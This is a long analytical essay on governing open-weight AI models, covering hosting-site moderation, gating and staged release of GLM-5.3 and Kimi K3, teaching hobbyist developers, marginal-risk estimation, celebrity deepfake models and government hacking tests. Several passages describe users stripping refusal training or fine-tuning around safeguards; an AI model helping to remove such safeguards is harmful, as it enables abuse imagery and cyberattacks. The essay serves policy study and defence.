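Rules for posts depend on a moderator being able to judge an item by looking at it. A moderator who opens a model sees only a few gigabytes of numbers and the uploader's description. Its outputs appear only when someone prompts it, and nobody can try every prompt. US law also forbids anyone to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) intentionally, so developers cannot test a model for it directly, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. And while a site can delete one video and leave the rest of an account alone, the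 only sure way to remove one picture from a model is to train it again without that picture.

Judging a model as a tool is no easier. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2022 dispute over a model that a machine learning researcher had trained on more than 130 million posts from a hate-filled message board. The researcher had the model post on the board over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Someone could use such a model to harass people or to study how to detect toxic speech, and Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first said the model could stay if its maker added warnings and made it harder for beginners to use, but staff later blocked it. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

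### How the checks would work

Proposals differ in who does the work and in how much an ordinary user would notice.

| Check | Who does most of the work | What the recipe student would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers and outside testers | Nothing, unless the rules cover small models |
| Delayed or staged release | Developers | New base models arrive some weeks later |
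| Gating | Developers and sites | A form, perhaps an identity check, perhaps a refusal |
| Automatic scanning of uploads | Sites | A short wait and a small risk of a false alarm |
| Shared lists of harmful files | Sites and child-protection hotlines | Nothing |
| Duty to act on reports | Sites | Nothing, unless someone reports his page |

*Testing before release* means trying to get the model to do dangerous things before the public can. For an open model, a useful test has to allow for users who will remove its refusal training and train it further. This is hard. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled the score on a test of exploiting software flaws. A test of GLM-5.2 would have badly understated what someone could make from it, although few hobbyists have Z.ai's computing power. The software around a model also matters.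 *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including what an AI agent has permission to do.

In a *delayed or staged release*, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, or only to chosen partners, and publishes the weights later. This gives outsiders time to test the model while their results can still change the decision to publish. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), finished its assessment on 8 July, when the weights had already been public for 22 days, and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights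 for 27 July, which left eleven days for outside testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American government institutes.

*Gating* lets a developer turn people away, but any approved user can pass the file on. If each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting a copy elsewhere, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 users, it is over 99 per cent. Gating therefore suits a model meant for a few dozen laboratories much better than one meant for the public, unless hosting sites also remove re-uploaded copies.

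*Automatic scanning* is easiest when it relies on what uploaders write. Some people advertise a harmful purpose in a model's name, tags or description, and software can search for those words. Software cannot yet detect a harmful purpose from the model's weights. Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem because one current technique involves prompting a model for illegal images, and researchers have not tried using newer methods of examining a model's internal workings for this task.

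*Shared lists* use hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file. If one site identifies a model built to produce abuse images, it can give other sites the hash without passing on the model itself, and they then block any upload that matches. False alarms are extremely rare because two different files almost never produce the same hash. But even a minor change to the file produces a different hash, so the list catches only exact copies. Compiling the list is also unpleasant and legally risky, because it can mean visiting hidden websites where abusers trade material.

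A *duty to act on reports* would require a site to review a model when someone complains, and to remove it if it breaks the rules. This takes little work when nobody complains, and it lets people report problems that a scanner could miss, as when a woman finds a model built to imitate her face. But the review starts only after the model is published. Kale and colleagues write that most of the industry already removes models after someone flags them instead of evaluating them first.

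### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The delay was surprising because the company's founder, Tang Jie, thought AI security came from openness and not from barriers, as Popa (2026) reported in July in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

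Z.ai said it would use the time to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. It gave selected partners early access and reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs to help defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

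The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, and people who downloaded them were no longer subject to most of these controls. Screening and monitoring happen on the servers that run a model, so Z.ai can do neither on someone else's machine. The refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it. Z.ai had admitted this beforehand, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). There is also no sign that the company removed the sensitive abilities. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the same scores for finding and exploiting flaws as the August announcement, though Z.ai may not have rerun the tests. By 6 September, other people had published 37 repackaged copies and three fine-tuned versions, and the page showed 410,074 downloads.

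IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai described the two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, but the model card gives no results from it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, concludes that nobody outside the company can judge the effect. It also doubts that the release helps attackers much, because the smallest repackaged copy takes up 217 gigabytes and anyone with the hardware to run that could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. The point about cost is fair, but the company behind a hosted model can cut an attacker off.

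A delay could still lengthen the head start that closed models give defenders. AISI (2026), the British institute, found that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. A two-week delay would lengthen the gap by roughly a tenth. The extra time would be worthwhile if the partners used it to repair software, but CAISI needed more than two weeks after the release of GLM-5.2 to finish its assessment.

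Other Chinese companies have since gone further. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an approving article in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax says it restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. If the public weights really lack those abilities, this protection will last longer than a delay would, at least until someone trains the abilities back in.

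### Censorship, false alarms and business interests

Critics object that these checks let private companies decide what people may share. The 2022 dispute supports their objection, because Hugging Face had no policy covering the model when it blocked it, and its chief executive had earlier suggested the model could stay. Supporters can reply that a site which refuses to host a file does not stop anyone from owning it or publishing it elsewhere. This reply is weaker if, instead of many sites, there is one so dominant that most people will never find a model it has removed. It would help if sites published their rules, gave reasons for each removal, allowed appeals and removed models only in clear cases, such as those built to produce images of child abuse, where the two camps hardly disagree.

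False alarms are a practical version of the same worry, and they are mainly an argument against automatic deletion. Hugging Face's second million models arrived at about 3,000 a day. Suppose that three of each day's 3,000 are built for abuse, and that a scanner catches all three but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 33 models a day, 30 of them wrongly. If the site deleted all 33 automatically, it would wrongly remove about 11,000 models a year, many of them probably uploaded by researchers whose work on hate speech or hacking uses the same words as abusive models. If a person instead spent twenty minutes checking each flagged model, the checks would take eleven hours a day, which a large site could easily staff.

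Researchers have trouble with the controls on closed models too. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Gating open models would extend this problem to them unless someone independent of the developer could approve researchers.

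Another objection is that checks favour large firms. A company that spends $100 million on training can easily afford a $50,000 safety test, but the same bill would end a volunteer project. The usual reply is to exempt small models and small developers. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 goes furthest. As KIberblick explains, it requires a security review only from companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion over twelve months. But Z.ai decides what the review covers, so the clause also gives it power over the cloud companies that could most easily undercut it.

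The most serious doubt is whether the companies want to check. A hosting site attracts users by having more models, and a developer attracts customers by releasing before its rivals. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, the site's owner will also profit from selling chips to run the models people download. Sites also have reasons to be careful, since business customers dislike scandal and the sites don't want to host illegal images. These reasons are strongest for material that is plainly illegal or embarrassing. They give a site little motive to check a model whose harms fall on strangers and are never traced back to the site, so many supporters of checks also want outside rules.

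### What Kale and colleagues ask for

Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, make some of the most specific requests of hosting sites. They want the sites to agree on common policies for finding and removing harmful models, and to enforce them consistently, so that an uploader rejected by one site cannot simply go to another. They also want sites to scan descriptions and other signals, employ enough staff for the number of models uploaded and downloaded, and share what they learn about offenders' behaviour with other companies and outside testers.

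They want policymakers to impose legal liability on people who intentionally develop or distribute models built to produce child abuse images or to "nudify" pictures of children. The makers of general models would not be liable under this proposal. They also propose that regulators examine how hosting sites, search engines and app stores keep such models from spreading, and what the makers of fine-tuning software do to prevent misuse. Vetted institutions would get a secure, legal way to test whether models can produce such images, since the law now forbids this most direct safety test.

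Developers would have to assess the risks to children before deployment and disclose whether they had filtered abuse material out of their training data. Few disclose much now. The team read the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that five had no model card. Only the documentation for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards that they do not describe.

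The paper acknowledges that a secure testing programme could leak, that companies will write vague disclosures unless someone sets a standard for them, and that narrow rules go out of date quickly while broad ones lead to uneven enforcement. The team replies that doing nothing is also a decision, and one that results in more victims. This is a strong argument for acting on child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere and have no legitimate use. It is harder to apply to hacking or hate speech, where the same model may serve both a criminal and the researcher trying to stop him.

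One of their fifteen open problems concerns people like the recipe student. They write that safety efforts usually address companies, while hobbyists who build on a company's model may lack the resources, incentives or oversight to keep its safeguards working. A student can weaken a safeguard by accident, and his model won't be on any list of harmful files. They count this among the most urgent problems and ask how to encourage good practice among hobbyists, but find little research on whether educating developers works. Such research is also hard, because people who study these communities risk harassment, and developers often become defensive when someone raises the harm their models might cause.

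## The case for teaching developers, and what teaching achieves

Checks on companies and hosting sites do little to stop a hobbyist from making a mistake at home. People who want to teach developers think that much of the harm from shared AI comes from such mistakes, and that the best place to prevent them is where beginners learn. Kale and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user does not intend it. The video the recipe student watched could have included a warning about this in one more minute.

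Teaching developers places no restrictions on them, so even people who oppose every restriction can support it. Good habits also last as long as other skills, and a student who has learned to test one model can test the next. But teaching reduces harm only if developers lack some knowledge that would prevent harm, and if they act differently once they learn it.

### Developers who see a problem but not a solution

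The best evidence on what developers lack comes from professionals. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie interviewed 40 of them from around the world in 2022. Only three knew nothing of the ethical debates in their field. Another 32 could name specific issues, usually biased data, and say something about why they mattered. Yet 27 of the 37 asked said they had been unsure, at some point in the previous five years, of the right thing to do with a model or dataset.

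When asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 respondents named colleagues, 11 named managers and nine said they had nowhere to go. One would have asked the people the system affected. None mentioned consulting a code of ethics. Eleven had no ethics training, and the 16 who had received some at work had learned only about research integrity, data security and privacy. All 38 who were asked whether developers should have ethics training said yes, though many disliked the idea of sitting through it. They wanted guidance during their daily work, preferably from experts.

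So most of these developers could see that there was a problem, but had little practice in solving it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes the same gap, in which an engineer may know that fairness matters without knowing how to design a fair system. It cites a survey by Evans and Maris in which people had particular trouble turning ethical requirements into design measures. Telling the recipe student to "be responsible" would therefore achieve little. Developers also miss some problems altogether. *The ethical agency of AI developers*, which also draws on interviews with 40 developers, reports that they often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make.

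Other interviewees knew what to do but could not do it, so a course would not have helped them. One had worked on a model that decided how much a bank should lend to people with no credit history, and saw that it lent much less to women. Their boss replied, "it is what it is". Of the four developers who described being blocked like this, three left the team or the company.

Hobbyists may be freer to act on a lesson because they have no boss to overrule them. But they also lack colleagues, whom the professionals most often asked for help. The interviewees' answers are a weak guide to what a sixteen-year-old knows, since 36 of the 40 had a master's degree or a doctorate.

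### What courses cover

A health AI course can cover ethics and still leave out what its students most need to learn, which is where health data come from and what that does to a model. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined the advertised curricula of 36 programmes at 21 American universities. Ethics appeared in 29 of them, but only eight covered the origins of data and their effect on models, and none of those eight was among the seven master's degrees. The count for ethics is generous, because a programme needed only a single public mention of fairness, privacy or regulatory compliance to be included.

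The origin of data matters because some of the worst failures in medical AI began there. One algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were because its designers had used the cost of care as a measure of illness, and less is spent on patients with poor access to care, however ill they are. A general lesson on fairness would probably not have exposed this, because someone had to ask what the numbers measured. In one of the eight programmes, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students work alongside intensive-care clinicians to learn how the records are produced.

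These are formal programmes with published curricula, though 26 of them are at least partly online. A video tutorial usually has no syllabus to inspect, and Giancotti and colleagues did not look for lessons on misuse or security. Someone could adapt their method to free courses and tutorial repositories. Two people would independently review the most-copied notebooks and record whether each one explains how others could misuse the result, how to test it, whether the files are safe to open and what to write on the model card. Without such a count, the complaint that free tutorials ignore these subjects is plausible but untested.

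Universities also have trouble finding people to teach the subject. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on 32 online discussions that the Computing Research Association held with a total of 202 experts. Many wanted ethics in every AI course, and some said that a single optional course had left graduates unprepared. They also said that they and their colleagues had little training in how to teach ethics. One teacher had to update an AI course every year. The volunteer who made the recipe student's video has even less time for this work and isn't paid to do it.

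### A hands-on course in Groningen

*Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a course on the ethics of language technology that began at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands in 2021. It is for final-year undergraduates who already know roughly how language models work. The course lasts six weeks, with a two-hour lecture and a two-hour practical session each week. Students do assignments in groups.

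The course follows the development of a language system, from the values behind the research to the way people report results. The fourth week covers misuse, the fifth documentation and the sixth evaluation. No week is listed for software security, so a hobbyist who took the whole course could still publish an unsafe file.

Most of the exercises make students do work they would otherwise take for granted. In one lecture, a student types out what people in the room are saying. The class then discusses whether the transcript counts as data, and whether it belongs to the speakers, the typist or the teachers who asked for it. Students notice that the typist has left things out, chosen spellings and added exclamation marks. In another exercise, they label the emotions in short texts and see how much they agree. A student who has argued over whether a sentence is angry or sad should be less inclined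 to treat a file of emotion labels as fact.

For their final project, the first class interviewed senior researchers, and the next two gave presentations in high schools. By 2024–25 students were making card games, podcasts and a children's book about a girl with a chatbot. One group built a website where visitors design a chatbot on a limited budget, choosing its data, its content filters and how much to spend on reducing bias. Of all the projects, the website would suit self-taught developers best, because they could use it without a teacher.

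Learning by teaching has some support. Nissim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who prepared to teach material learned it better than people who only studied it. They judge the course itself a "great success" based on the students' projects and comments. One student claimed to have learned more from preparing a school presentation than in three years of the degree. But students wrote many of these comments in reflections they had to submit for assessment, which gave them good reason to be positive. Nissim and colleagues report no test before and after the course, no comparison group and no information about what graduates went on to build.

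### Learning circles among librarians

The "We are AI" course needs much less from its teachers. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a *learning circle*, a small group of volunteers who study together without an expert. One or two facilitators organise the meetings and keep the discussion going, using free materials from the course website. The course has five 90-minute sessions, each with a warm-up, a video of about ten minutes, and exercises in pairs or small groups. Participants have no homework and don't need to know any programming.

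In the first session, participants write a recipe for chicken noodle soup as an example of an algorithm, then discuss whose is best. They find that the answer depends on whether the judge is a chef, a parent or a café owner. Later sessions cover how computers learn from data, who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone, and bias in hiring. In the hiring session, participants try out an invented company's simulated hiring system, which discriminates badly. In the final session, they consider a system that scores the risk to children in neglect and abuse cases, and discuss what they themselves could do about such systems.

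The team tested the course on 15 librarians and other staff at New York University in summer 2023, and on 26 at its Abu Dhabi campus that autumn. Two librarians from the summer group ran the autumn course. Participants rated their own understanding out of 10 before and after the course.

| Group | Took part | Completed both surveys | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 12 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
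| Autumn 2023 | 26 | 18 | 4.19 | 5.89 |

The gains are fairly large, and the second group's gain suggests that a newly trained facilitator can run the course. But eight of the 26 people in that group did not complete both surveys. If those eight learned nothing, the group's average gain falls from 1.7 points to about 1.2. The ratings measure how well people thought they understood AI, and that may rise just because the subject has become less intimidating. Most participants still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. Some said they would be more careful with their own data or start new circles, and some volunteered to run the course again.

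The course was designed for people who don't build AI, so none of this shows how it would work on developers. The format would still transfer easily to a coding club, because it is free and the facilitator doesn't have to be an expert. A club would need different exercises, such as swapping models and looking for faults in each other's work.

### Whether teaching changes what people do

Most evaluations of computing ethics courses measure satisfaction or self-reported awareness, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026). For example, 85 per cent of students in a Harvard programme agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had made them more interested in the moral issues. These measures don't show how much students learned, or whether what they learned will change the software they write.

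Abdalla and colleagues also describe two studies by Horton and colleagues that followed attitudes for longer. First-year students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in handling ethical problems after a technical course included an ethics module. More modules in the same semester did not raise their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters and recovered when students took another module. If the effect fades this quickly, occasional reminders may work better than one long course. Reminders would be hard to provide through tutorials, which many people use only once.

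A broader survey had mixed results. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, developed a questionnaire on how people in computing think about its social effects, and gave it to samples of 474 and 464 students and professionals. People who had taken an ethics course scored higher on some measures of reflection and of confidence in their ability to act. They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve problems, which is nearly the opposite of what most such courses are meant to teach. We can't tell from the survey whether the courses caused either difference, because people who choose an ethics course may already think differently.

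A randomised experiment avoids that problem. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Most of the professionals were over 40. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and responded to 11 dilemmas on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. About half were first told that the company's culture was based on the code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

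The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could either copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code and 47 of the 56 who did not chose to stay late, which is 84 per cent of each group.

This is good evidence against expecting much from a page of principles, but it does not rule out a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a single question. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that reminder. Participants received no teaching beyond reading a document, which is much less than six weeks of practical exercises.

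A more encouraging result came from a dilemma based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which participants decided whether to write software that detects an official test and behaves differently during it. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Of the 105 professionals, 42 agreed and only one mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may influence developers more than principles do. They may be right, but the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with, and they also knew how badly the scandal had ended for the company.

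All these answers concern imaginary situations. Abdalla and colleagues came closer to real conduct by asking 129 computer science students and recent graduates, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics, about their job searches. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. When someone's choice of companies conflicted with a concern they had expressed, such as not wanting to work for the military, the researchers asked them to explain. Common answers were that they needed the money or that unethical workplaces were impossible to avoid. One respondent would take an internship from any employer, however unethical, to avoid homelessness.

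The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it can't show that the teaching failed; the students might have cared even less without it. Turning down a job is also a much bigger sacrifice than most of what a hobbyist would be taught to do in a safety lesson. The recipe student could describe his model's limits in ten minutes and lose nothing. I expect teaching to work best for easy precautions like this, but none of these studies tested it on hobbyists who publish models.

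### Reaching people who never enrol

A self-taught developer may never take a course, so a lesson has to appear in something he already uses. The recipe student's notebook has several places where its makers could either explain a precaution or build it into the code.

| Step | What the tutorial could explain | What the starter code could do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a model | Why it matters who uploaded the file | Fetch it from the original developer, in a format that holds only numbers |
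| Preparing examples | Why to leave out private details and note where the text came from | Ask for the source and save the answer with the examples |
| Fine-tuning | That training can weaken refusals by accident | Run the same short safety test before and after, and show any change |
| Publishing | What a model card is for | Keep the model private until he has filled in the card |

Defaults reach people who aren't paying attention, including most beginners who run code without reading it. Suppose 200 people who follow a tutorial each year would make a certain mistake. If half of them notice a warning and half of those act on it, the warning prevents 50 mistakes. If the code takes the precaution by default and 90 per cent leave the setting alone, the default prevents 180. But a bad default repeats the same mistake for everyone who keeps it, and people who never learn why a precaution exists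 may drop it when they change tools.

The model card combines both approaches. Kale and colleagues say that documenting safeguards gives developers a natural point to pause, and they cite a study by Nunes and colleagues in which filling in a card prompted developers to think further about ethics. Kale and colleagues also cite research that found that intellectual stimulation is a main motive for hobbyist developers, so a tutorial that challenges learners to make their own model misbehave might hold their attention better than a warning.

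The makers of a popular notebook could test whether this teaching works by randomly showing users one of two versions and counting how many in each group describe their model's limits when they publish it. If 10 per cent normally do so, about 700 publishers in each group would be enough to reliably detect a rise to 15 per cent. The test would measure something people did, though it would cover only documentation and not harm.

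A beginner who uses a coding agent may leave these choices to it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports early evidence that some developers write ethical principles into the files that instruct their agents. A starter repository could include such a file. Nobody yet knows whether agents follow the principles. The paper also raises the question of whether developers notice fewer ethical problems when an agent does the work.

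Mentors can answer questions that no tutorial anticipates. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) finds that AI developers lack a strong community that can scrutinize the ethics of their choices. A few experienced members of a chat server could offer to look at a model before its maker publishes it. Members of r/LocalLLaMA already review one another's benchmarks, so this would extend an existing habit. However, the offer would only reach people who ask for help, and a mentor skilled at training models may know little about misuse.

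Clubs can set rules, and so can hackathons, which are short competitions to build something. Cowit and colleagues recommend student clubs and makerspaces as less formal places to learn about AI. A club could ask a second member to try to break each model before a demonstration, and a hackathon could award some of its points for testing. The rules would have to be quick to follow. Developers told Griffin and colleagues that deadlines and the struggle to get anything working left little room for ethics, and hackathon participants face both pressures.

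Foundations and companies that pay for free courses, or lend computing power to them, could make safety lessons a condition of their support. They could also require a published syllabus and a regular review, which Giancotti and colleagues recommend for university programmes. These conditions would not reach volunteers who take no money. Heavy paperwork might also drive away people who run small courses and leave the large course companies, so funders would do better to supply a ready-made lesson than to demand a long report.

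### People who already know

Teaching does not stop someone who intends harm. Kale and colleagues write that people who sexually exploit children work together to get around safeguards, and that some fine-tune models on their own computers using software with a simple graphical interface. They would learn nothing they need from a lesson on consent, and a careless lesson could help them if it explained a weakness in enough detail to exploit it. Model cards carry a similar risk, since a description of safeguards that helps honest users choose a well-protected model also helps offenders find an unprotected one.

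Other developers mean no harm but have considered the objections and rejected them. Someone who thinks refusal training is censorship will not change his mind because a tutorial explains what refusal training does.

How much teaching can achieve therefore depends on how much harm comes from carelessness. Suppose that 60 of every 100 harmful models result from carelessness and 40 are deliberate, and that lessons reach half of the careless developers and change how half of those work. Teaching would then prevent 15 of the 100. The 40 deliberate ones would remain, and they could easily do more damage than the accidental ones because their makers intend harm.

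## How much free models add to deliberate misuse

How much free models add to deliberate misuse depends on what offenders could do without them. Opponents of restrictions tend to argue that offenders could do nearly as much with photo editors, hacking tools and search engines, which existed first. Supporters of checks argue that free models bring in offenders who could never have used those older tools. Each side may be right about a different crime, and the evidence on sexual pictures of real people is very different from the evidence on hacking.

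### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk one crime at a time. The comparison can be with older technology or with closed models. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, but either camp can use the method. Applied to scam emails in an imaginary town, it works like this:

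| Step | What the analyst works out | Scam emails in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Small-time fraudsters write scam emails with a free model |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | They already send 1,000 a day |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops it | Spam filters catch 95 per cent, so 50 arrive |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given those defences | They now send 1,400 and the filters catch the same share, so 70 arrive, 20 more than before |
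| 5. New defences | How easily people can respond | Better filters, built with AI, catch 97 per cent, so 42 arrive |
| 6. Assumptions | What the estimate depends on | Filters catch AI-written scams as easily as others |

Fewer scams reach the town than before, even though the fraudsters use the model every day. But this result depends heavily on the assumption in the last row. If the old filters caught only 80 per cent of the extra 400 emails, 80 of them would get through instead of 20.

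The result also depends on what the free model is compared with. If the fraudsters could get equally good emails from a closed chatbot, AI would have made the problem worse, but releasing free weights would have added almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people sometimes get around their safeguards too.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against the six steps. Those studies may still have been right, but on their own they did not establish that open models increased the danger. The method leaves out the benefits of a release, so a model with some marginal risk may still be worth publishing. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

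Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves in early 2024. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual pictures of real people.

### Sexual pictures of real people

People used photo editors to make sexualised images of real people long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated over 100,000 such images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still thought open models added a lot. Someone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and once that version is public, people with no skill can use it. Users can also easily get past an open model's guardrails, whereas a company running a closed model can block such requests.

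The defences are also weak. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, and offenders can share the pictures through anonymous or encrypted channels. The team thought it more practical to act against the pictures and the model versions made to produce them than against image models in general.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured the supply of these models. For ethical reasons, they generated no images and used the information that hosting sites publish about each model. On Civitai, uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity", and a first look showed that almost all models with this tag were for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The researchers collected all 34,439 of them, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024.

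Four-fifths of these models were adapters, the same kind of file that the recipe student made. The supply was growing, with almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded any, half had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Not all the people depicted were famous. More than a thousand models had tags referring to Instagram, and one person had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

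The study's best-known figure, that 96 per cent of the models target women, comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues gathered 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They read each name and description to decide whether the model was for depicting a real person. They found 2,083 that were, and the 96 per cent is a share of these. The share is probably similar in the larger collection, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded models were of women.

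The number of models meant for sexual pictures is harder to determine. In the large collection, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 per cent had the tag "nude". In the hand-labelled sample, 257 of the 2,083 models (about one in eight) also had names that suggested sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many makers hide a sexual purpose to stay within the sites' rules, which is plausible because the rules forbid advertising it.

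A download count doesn't measure how many pictures people made or how many people were hurt by them. One person may download the same file three times, never open it, or use it for a harmless film poster, while another may make thousands of pictures from a single download. If one download in a hundred led to five sexual pictures, the total would be about 745,000. If one in ten led to twenty, it would be about 30 million. The data are compatible with either total, and they exclude every model that someone trained at home and never published.

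The count does show that many free, ready-made models of specific people exist, and photo editors had no equivalent. The case for a considerable marginal risk therefore rests on how many models there are and how easy they are to use, and it is a good case even without a count of pictures. A better estimate would need a representative sample of the pictures victims report, with a record of what made each one. Researchers could then see what shares came from open models, closed services and ordinary editing.

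### What the child-protection figures count

Hotlines and police already count sexual images of children. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of them. According to Kale and colleagues, it received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, over sixty times the 7,000 they give for an earlier period.

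Some of that rise may come from AI developers reporting existing images in their training data rather than from offenders generating more. Developers compare this data with lists of known abuse images, and US law requires them to report abuse material they find. Such reports are related to AI even though no model made the images. A company that scanned one very large dataset could file thousands of them in a week without any change in what offenders do. The figure that Kale and colleagues quote does not separate these reports from reports of generated images, so it cannot be used to count images made with AI, let alone those made with open models.

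The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, provides a more relevant measure. It has seen reports of AI-generated abuse material rise by 400 per cent, or fivefold, since 2024. But the percentage doesn't show how many reports there were without a starting number, and reports can also rise because more people are looking for the material.

Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 1 in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. In another, 13 per cent of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI to make the material. An Australian survey of young people produced a much higher figure, 41 per cent, but its question was about digital manipulation, which could include edits made in an ordinary photo editor. The victims in these surveys could not be expected to know whether the model was open or closed.

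There is still good reason to connect open models with child sexual abuse imagery, because offenders who fine-tune them at home on abuse images can make new pictures of the same victims. Generated pictures also make it harder for investigators to find children who are being abused now, because there is more material to search.

Hotlines could clear up much of the confusion by publishing separate totals for material found in training data, generated pictures and written requests. The best evidence of the share due to open models would come from offenders' seized computers, where police can see which models the offender had installed and what they made with them.

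### The British tests of July 2026

Governments measure hacking ability more directly, by giving models hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The British institute used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It sorted them by the experience a person would typically need:

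| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI, the American institute, also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the closed models that AISI had matched it with.

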